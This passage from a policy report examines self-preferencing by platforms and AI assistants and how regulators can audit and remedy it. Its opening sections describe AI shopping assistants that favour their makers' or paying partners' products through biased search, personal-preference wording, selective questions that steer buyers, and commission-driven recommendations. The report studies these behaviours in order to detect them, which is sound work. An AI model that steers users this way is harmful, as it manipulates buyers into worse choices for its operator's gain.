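An assistant that searches the web narrows its options in stages. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) distinguishes between finding a page about a brand, mentioning the brand in the answer, and recommending it. An investigator could ask an assistant 100 questions for which its owner's product and a rival's are equally suitable, then count how often each product reaches each stage to see where it drops out.

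| Stage | Owner's product | Rival's product |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant opens a page about it | 80 | 40 |
| Answer mentions it | 60 | 30 |
| Answer recommends it | 30 | 15 |

The assistant recommends the owner's product twice as often. But once it has opened a page, it treats the products alike, mentioning three-quarters of them and recommending half of those, so any bias is in the search. If the investigator had pasted descriptions of both products into the question, the test would have found no difference. Haupt makes a similar point about assistants that act for users, which can favour their maker by choosing which shops to consider and which pages to open. Haupt's proposed definition for rankings would apply to each of these choices too.

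An assistant could also favor its owner's product through wording, by mentioning it as often as a rival's but calling only the owner's product "my pick". Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. To detect such wording, an investigator can replace the product names with letters and have people rate how strongly each answer recommends each product.

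Most of the answers also included a question to the user, which gives the assistant another way to steer the choice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study a platform that asks about the features a sponsored product is best at. Suppose a shop's cable charges fastest but breaks soonest. If its assistant asks only how important fast charging is, the buyer can answer honestly and still end up with a cable that doesn't last. To test for this, an investigator can write down a buyer's needs in advance, then compare the assistant's recommendation after asking its own questions with its recommendation when it gets the whole list at the start.

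Finally, an assistant may give different answers to the same question. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured the overlap between two answers as the number of products in both, divided by the number in either. The average was 0.42 for AI Overviews, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.18 for ChatGPT. If two ChatGPT answers named five products each, they would have only one or two in common. These figures are slightly too low, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, but one screenshot of a biased answer is still poor evidence that an assistant is biased. Not every assistant varies this much. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports that when researchers typed questions into Rufus by hand, they got the same answer whenever they repeated one.

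### A test with swapped names

An investigator can combine these methods as follows.

1. Decide which kind of favouritism to test, and choose the candidate products and the quality measure before seeing any answers.
2. Collect questions that real users have asked. Put them to the assistant in the app or website that customers use, with a new session each time, and count the stages from page to recommendation.
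3. Write a second set of prompts that each contain descriptions of two products. Make four versions of each, so that each description appears with each company's name and in each position.
4. Put the second set to assistants from companies that make neither product.
5. Save every answer, with the date and the name of the model.

The second step uses the app because the API can give different answers. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to ChatGPT's website and its API within a second of each other, the websites cited in the two answers overlapped by only 12% on average. The third step can still use the API, which gives the investigator more control, but the results may not apply to the app.

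The fourth step accounts for how well known each brand is. Chu and Hou (*Incumbent Advantage*, 2026) gave three AI models skincare products with identical specifications and found that the models recommended well-known brands every time. An assistant might recommend a product 70% of the time when the product carries the name of the assistant's maker and 50% when it carries a rival's.

| Assistant tested | Recommended under the maker's name | Recommended under the rival's name | Difference |
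|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| An unrelated company's | 62% | 50% | 12 points |

The unrelated assistant has no stake in either company and still prefers the maker's name by 12 points, probably because it is better known. The remaining 8 points are the evidence of self-preferencing.

The investigator should also vary the quality gap between the two descriptions to find how much better the rival has to be before the assistant recommends it. A model that always chooses the famous brand when everything else is equal may have only a slight preference for it. In Chu and Hou's tests, the famous brands lost their lead when a competitor's rating was less than 0.1 stars higher.

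Repeating a question is useful for measuring how much the answers vary, but it adds less information than asking a new one. If N answers come from m repeats of each question, they are worth about

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers, where ρ is how alike the answers to one question are, from 0 to 1. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the budget is 1,000 answers. Asking 100 questions ten times each is worth 270 independent answers, and the margin of error on a share near 50% is about 6 points. Asking 200 questions five times each is worth 455, and the margin is 4.6 points.

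Saving the answers matters because companies withdraw models quickly. When Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat the flight-booking tests a month after Wu and colleagues published them, they could access only two of the 23 models.

### A trained tendency or a commercial instruction

An assistant may favour its maker because its training text praised the company, because its hidden instructions mention the company's products, or because someone paid for the recommendation. Several kinds of evidence can help distinguish these causes.

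If the preference disappears when the investigator runs the same model without the company's software, as with Claude Code, the software is responsible. This doesn't prove a commercial motive, because in the identity experiments a single line telling GPT-4o its name was enough to produce a preference. If the preference remains, training is the more likely cause.

Investigators can also test for self-preference by telling the model that it belongs to a rival company. If the model favors its own company, its preference should shift to the rival, whereas an instruction to recommend a particular product should have the same effect under either identity.

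Timing can help distinguish paid recommendations from tendencies left by training. Such a tendency stays roughly constant until the company updates the model, while an operator can change an instruction overnight. If an assistant begins to recommend a hotel chain on the day a commission agreement starts, and its answers about other subjects don't change, the likely explanation is an instruction or a change in the search software. The same is true if its recommendations shift from one airline to another as the size of their commissions changes.

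A weaker clue is whether unrelated assistants have the same preference. Those trained on similar text will probably all favor a famous brand. If only one assistant favors certain products, and its owner earns money on only those products, the preference is harder to attribute to the training text.

None of these tests can show whether a company trained a preference into a model on purpose, for example by rewarding answers that recommend its products, or whether the preference arose by accident. To find out, an investigator would need the company's training records, including the instructions it gave to the people or models that graded answers. Researchers may get some access in the EU, where the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026.

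## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

When an investigation finds self-preferencing, the remedy depends on the form the favouritism takes. The table lists seven remedies, from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Remedy | What the platform has to do | What the regulator has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its ranking criteria, mark its own products or name the supplier it picked | Whether users notice and choose differently |
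| Choice of default | Let users pick the default service | How many users switch, and whether the order of the options sways them |
| Neutral ranking | Rank all products by the same criteria, ignoring ownership | Bias, which requires a quality measure |
| Equal display | Give rivals the same photos, boxes and functions | How often each service appears, and with which features |
| Fair access | Offer rivals the same functions, data and terms as its own products get | Price, speed and failure rates for own and third-party products |
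| Monitored algorithm | Keep logs, randomise some traffic and let an auditor test the code | Errors in the platform's predictions, separately for own and third-party products |
| Separation | Sell the competing business | What users would lose if one company no longer ran both |

Disclosure works only if users can act on it. If a shop marks its own cable "our brand", buyers still don't know that 6% of those cables fail within a year, compared with 2% of the rival's. Letting users choose a default has a similar limit, and some people find it a nuisance. Google's (2025) reply to a consultation on the Digital Markets Act (DMA) lists choice screens among the law's benefits, but also cites a survey in which 59% of Europeans preferred going straight to their apps.

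A heavier remedy can need less checking afterwards than a lighter one. Under a neutral ranking rule, regulators have to measure quality again whenever the products change, whereas a platform that has sold its competing business has no products of its own left to favour. Regulators need the evidence for such a separation beforehand, because it is hard to reverse.

### Airline reservation systems

In the early 1980s, US travel agents booked flights through computer systems that airlines owned, such as American's Sabre and United's Apollo. The systems listed their owners' flights first, so agents booked more of them. From November 1984, federal rules required unbiased displays and banned discrimination in the fees airlines paid for bookings made through the systems.

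As the US Department of Justice explained in 2003, the display rule let each system choose its ranking criteria, but the airline's identity could not be one of them. The system also had to disclose the criteria to the airlines it listed.

Two government departments agreed that screen bias had virtually disappeared under the rule, according to *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. But the Transportation Department found that airlines with a reservation system still earned at least 9% more revenue than they would have without one. Its researchers called this extra revenue the "halo effect" of an airline's ties with the agents who used its system (Department of Transportation, 1988).

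Part of the advantage probably came from how the systems worked. An agent could confirm a seat on the owner's flight instantly, but might wait minutes or hours for a seat on another airline. Some functions took fewer keystrokes for the owner's flights. A rival's flight could therefore be listed first and still be harder to book.

Fees were another problem. To comply with the ban on discriminatory fees, United and American each charged all airlines the same fee. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986) reports that this lowered fees for some airlines but raised them for others by more than 250% on Apollo, United's system, and by at least 500% on Sabre, American's. United and American paid their fees to themselves. Two years later, GAO's *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* put the major systems' booking fees at double their costs.

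The Justice Department concluded that the ban on biased displays and the ban on unequal functions, which was strengthened after 1984, appeared to have met their goals without serious side effects. The rules meant to bring in new competitors had failed, and the number of systems fell from six in 1984 to four in 1990.

Poor data made the remaining advantage hard to assess. A consultant hired by 11 rival airlines assumed the rules had removed half of the owners' extra revenue, while United assumed they had removed all of it. GAO found both sides had made arbitrary adjustments to figures from before the rules. In 1992, GAO still warned that the Transportation Department could not monitor the systems properly without continuous data.

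US airlines later sold the systems, and the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of the rules. The department kept the ban on biased displays for another six months, because a system that no airline owns can still sell an airline the top position. The Justice Department had once favoured a rule that airlines pay the systems nothing, which would also have prevented such sales. An AI assistant that takes commissions presents the same problem, even if its maker sells none of the products it recommends.

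### Shopping boxes and the Featured Offer

After the European Commission's 2017 decision, Google opened its shopping box to rival comparison services through an auction. Google Shopping bids against them as a separate unit that is supposed to pay for its bids out of its own income.

Suppose two comparison services each earn 50 cents from a shop when someone clicks on one of its products. If they bid against each other for a place in Google's shopping results, the price rises to nearly 50 cents a click, and Google collects it whoever wins. A rival can therefore win half the places and have almost nothing left after paying Google. A regulator needs to know how much income the winners keep, as well as how many places they win. It also needs Google Shopping's accounts, because if that unit could run at a loss, it would outbid everyone with money that stays within Google.

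The European Commission's July 2026 decision still listed comparison shopping among the services that Google favours, even after the auction was introduced. The Commission applied a different law and looked at the whole results page, so it did not assess the auction alone.

Amazon's 2022 commitments to the Commission covered the design of the page in more detail. Amazon agreed to treat all sellers equally when it chooses the Featured Offer, and to show a second offer when one differs enough in price or delivery. It also agreed to let Prime sellers choose their own carriers and to stop using sellers' unpublished data to compete with them. An independent trustee monitors compliance.

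There is little public evidence of what this changed. If 85 of every 100 buyers took the Featured Offer before the change, and 83 take it now while two take the second offer, the new box would have moved only two buyers. The first box may matter more, so the trustee should also count how often it goes to Amazon, to sellers who use Amazon's warehouses and to sellers who use other carriers when their offers have similar prices and delivery times.

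### Why a French remedy may have backfired

Websites sell advertising space with two tools: an ad server, which manages the space, and an exchange, which runs auctions among advertisers. Google supplies both. In June 2021, France's competition authority fined it €220 million for using each tool to favour the other. Google promised to give rival exchanges the same auction data as its own exchange from June 2022.

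Decarolis and Li reasoned that if the remedy worked, websites would attract more advertisers and earn more. Instead, on the 50 most popular sites, the average number of advertisers fell by 50% in France and 22% in comparable countries, and advertising revenue fell by 57% in France and 11% elsewhere. They also compared France with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that had tracked France before the change, and again found a sharp divergence afterwards.

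Decarolis and Li's explanation is that websites choose the exchange, but the choice also affects advertisers. Most advertisers buy through Google's tools, which worked badly with rival exchanges. From 2017, a default setting in one of these tools reduced bids on rival exchanges, and it applied to over 99% of campaigns. Decarolis and Li estimate that advertisers got about ten times more value from websites using Google's exchange than from those using a rival's. The French remedy made rival exchanges more attractive to websites but did not make them work better for advertisers. Li writes in *Dominating Ancillary Product Markets via Self-Preferencing* that this pushed websites towards technology that advertisers disliked.

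Suppose each of 100 websites would save €100 a month by switching to a rival exchange, but each switch leads advertisers to spend €300 less across all the sites. A website that switches alone bears only €3 of that loss, so it gains €97. If all 100 switch, each saves €100 but loses €300.

Google's incentives also change. When a website uses both Google's ad server and its exchange, Google earns money on both, which gives it a reason to keep the ad server cheap and attract more websites. Once websites move to rival exchanges, Google earns less from each website and has less reason to keep the ad server cheap.

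In the simulations, the French remedy lowered the combined welfare of websites and advertisers by 0.15%. Closing just over 0.3% of the gap that advertisers perceived between Google's exchange and its rivals would have offset the loss. Selling off Google's exchange would have lowered welfare by 2.89% if it improved the rivals only for websites, but raised welfare if it also closed more than 5.49% of the gap advertisers perceived.

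I would put more weight on the mechanism than on these percentages. A 0.15% loss is hard to reconcile with a 57% fall in revenue, and anything else that affected French advertising in mid-2022 would look like an effect of the remedy. The study also doesn't measure whether Google favoured its exchange less afterwards, and the remedy may have achieved that while still leaving websites worse off.

A platform can also replace one restriction with another. Decarolis and Li give the example of Apple, which, after a Commission fine, lifted its ban on telling users about cheaper payment options, then introduced fees of 5% and 10% on purchases made outside its store.

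### Disputed effects of the DMA on Google Search

Google had made more than 20 changes to its European results page before the September 2026 redesign. Google says in *An update on our compliance with the DMA* that it added free boxes for comparison sites, removed a feature showing flight information and made some maps less clickable.

Google's consultation reply cites a survey of 5,000 European consumers by the firm Nextrade. Six in ten said they had to search for longer than before the DMA. Among people who travel at least once a month, 42% found flight and hotel results less helpful, and a third of all respondents thought search results had become less relevant. These answers rely on people's memories of a page from over a year earlier. Search also changed in other ways in that time, and without a comparison group outside the EU, the survey can't separate those changes from the DMA's effects.

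An experiment gives better evidence. In late 2024, Google removed the hotel features from its results for some users in Germany, Belgium and Estonia. Bethell (2024), a legal director at Google, reports in *Sharing data on our DMA hotels test* that these users were less satisfied, took longer to find hotels and gave up more often. Traffic to hotels fell by more than 10%, while traffic to comparison sites stayed largely flat. Bethell gives no figures for satisfaction or for the size of the test.

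Skift's *Online Travel to Google* (2024) describes a draft letter in which the comparison sites' trade group argued that Google had designed the changes in its test to create conflict and a political backlash. This fits Höppner's argument that the removals were Google's own choice.

To answer this objection, a regulator should ask for tests of a page with Google's hotel features, a page without them, and a page on which rivals have the same features. Google's test compared only the first two. Suppose 80% of users find a hotel on the first page, 70% on the second and 79% on the third. Google's test would show a loss of ten points, although complying by giving rivals the same features would lose only one.

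A remedy that treats all comparison sites equally can still hurt the hotels they list, so a regulator has to track both groups. Data from the hotel technology firm Mirai, reported by PPC Land, show that hotels in regions covered by the DMA had 30% fewer clicks and 36% fewer direct bookings than hotels elsewhere. This supports Google's claim that hotels lost traffic, but not its claim that the law made the loss unavoidable. Hotels, airlines and railways warned in their CER statement that Google's solutions could favour intermediaries over direct offers.

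The evidence on the September 2026 redesign has the same problem. Foo reports in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* that Google tested the redesign on millions of Europeans and found high dissatisfaction, with many people retyping their queries. Without the data, nobody outside Google can tell how much of the dissatisfaction was a reaction to an unfamiliar page. A test lasting several months would show whether it fades.

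### Neutrality rules for AI models

Companies that sell access to AI models also sell applications that compete with their customers' applications. In 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Ramzanali and Wheeler propose barring model providers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality of service, cutting off customers for competing with them, or using customers' data to copy their products. They compare these rules with the duties governments once placed on railways and telegraph companies.

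Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) opposes banning model providers from selling applications, because their skills benefit users, and supports a narrower rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. It also argues that cutting developers off would probably not work while they can switch to another provider or to cheap Chinese open models, though the few large providers might all refuse to serve them.

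A regulator could check compliance with such a rule by sending identical requests through the provider's own application and a rival's, at random times, and comparing delay, errors and price. Suppose the provider's coding agent gets its first words back in 0.8 seconds and a rival's in 1.4 seconds. The provider may attribute the gap to its agent reusing text it has already processed, so the test should include text that neither application has sent before. The rule also has to define "similar customers", because a large buyer's discount isn't necessarily discrimination.

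These rules protect applications from the companies that supply their models. They don't cover an operator whose router favours its own model over a supplier's, so other remedies are needed there. The lightest is to disclose which model answered, as Microsoft and GitHub already do. Customers can then count how often each model answers, but they can't tell from this whether another model would have done better.

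Logs like those in Haupt's audit protocol fill part of the gap. For a router, each entry would list the model chosen and every candidate's predicted quality and price, including candidates the router ruled out early.

Random test traffic shows how users respond to models that the router seldom picks. Suppose a router handles a million queries a day and sends a random 0.1% of them to either its owner's model or a rival's, with equal probability. It excludes queries that either model would probably fail. Each model then gets 500 queries a day. If users accept about 80% of the answers, a day's data is enough to reliably detect a gap of about seven percentage points between the models' acceptance rates, and a month's data a gap of about 1.3. Business customers should be able to opt out, because some can't let certain suppliers see their data.

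A router that passes these tests may still send too little traffic to outside models if those models improve with use. In the routing model by Zhang and colleagues, a neutral operator compares today's quality with today's price. With the numbers used earlier, the outside model costs 0.15 per query to run, the operator pays 0.2 for it, and a neutral router keeps the easiest fifth of queries. On those queries, the outside answers are better by 0.15 on average, which equals their running cost. Sending them out would therefore lose nothing overall today, and the extra traffic would make the outside model's answers to every query 0.02 better in the next period.

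The neutral operator still keeps the easy queries, because it would pay 0.2 for an improvement worth 0.15. The outside firm might also capture most of the later benefit by raising its price. A neutrality rule doesn't fix this, since the operator isn't favouring anyone. The outside firm could charge less for easy queries and treat the loss as an investment, or a regulator could require a minimum share of traffic for outside models.

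A minimum share of traffic is wasteful if the traffic doesn't improve the outside firm's model, which is likely when customers forbid training on their queries. The firm could show whether traffic helps by training one version with a month of routed queries and one without, then comparing them on new queries. A fair calculation would also include any improvement the operator's own model gets from traffic.

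### A plan for checking

The regulator needs a baseline from before the platform knew about the remedy, and ideally from before the investigation. It should also have a comparison group. If the ranking advantage of the platform's own products falls from 4 places to 1.5 in the EU, where the remedy applies, and from 4 to 3.5 elsewhere, the remedy accounts for about 2 of the 2.5 places. This comparison fails if the platform changes its ranking everywhere at once, as Amazon seems to have done in October 2023. In that case, the positions of other well-known brands are a better control.

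Before testing, the regulator should publish the largest ranking advantage it will accept for a platform's own products. One place would be reasonable for a shop, since major brands that Amazon doesn't own gained 0.7 places in the study by Farronato and colleagues. The whole likely range of the measured advantage has to be below this threshold, so that a platform can't pass just because the sample was small.

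| Advantage measured after the remedy | Likely range | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 places | 0.3 to 0.9 | Pass |
| 0.6 places | −0.2 to 1.4 | Collect more data |
| 1.8 places | 1.3 to 2.3 | Fail |

Platforms change constantly, so the test has to be repeated, which makes false alarms more likely. If monthly results are independent, a compliant platform with a 5% chance of failing each test has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. Acting only after two failures in a row reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to under 3%, but delays action by a month.

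A design change can make the old test useless. When Google moves comparison sites into a new box, for example, their position in the ordinary list no longer matters much. The platform should notify the regulator of major design changes and show the old and new versions to random groups of users for a few weeks. A change of ownership should also trigger a new test. Ramzanali and Wheeler noted in May 2026 that SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok models, had signalled that it would probably buy Cursor. Grok would then be one of the company's own products in Cursor's router.

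After the airline rules, the owners still had an advantage beyond the on-screen ranking, so the regulator should track fees and functions as well as rank. Suppose a rival sells 1,000 cables a month at €8 each, supplies them at €6.40 each, and pays the platform a 15% commission. Its monthly profit is €400. A neutral ranking raises its sales to 1,200, but the platform raises the commission to 18%. The rival's profit falls to €192, even though a test of the ranking alone would find that the remedy had worked completely.

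The platform also needs a reason to comply. Johannes Reck, who runs the travel booking site GetYourGuide, wrote on LinkedIn that Google would keep paying fines as long as that was cheaper than complying, and called for recurring fines, PhocusWire reported. The DMA allows them. Google had 60 days to comply with the July decision, after which the European Commission could impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of its daily turnover for each day. At Alphabet's annual turnover of about €357 billion, the maximum is roughly €49 million a day, so ten days at that rate would exceed the original €460 million fine.
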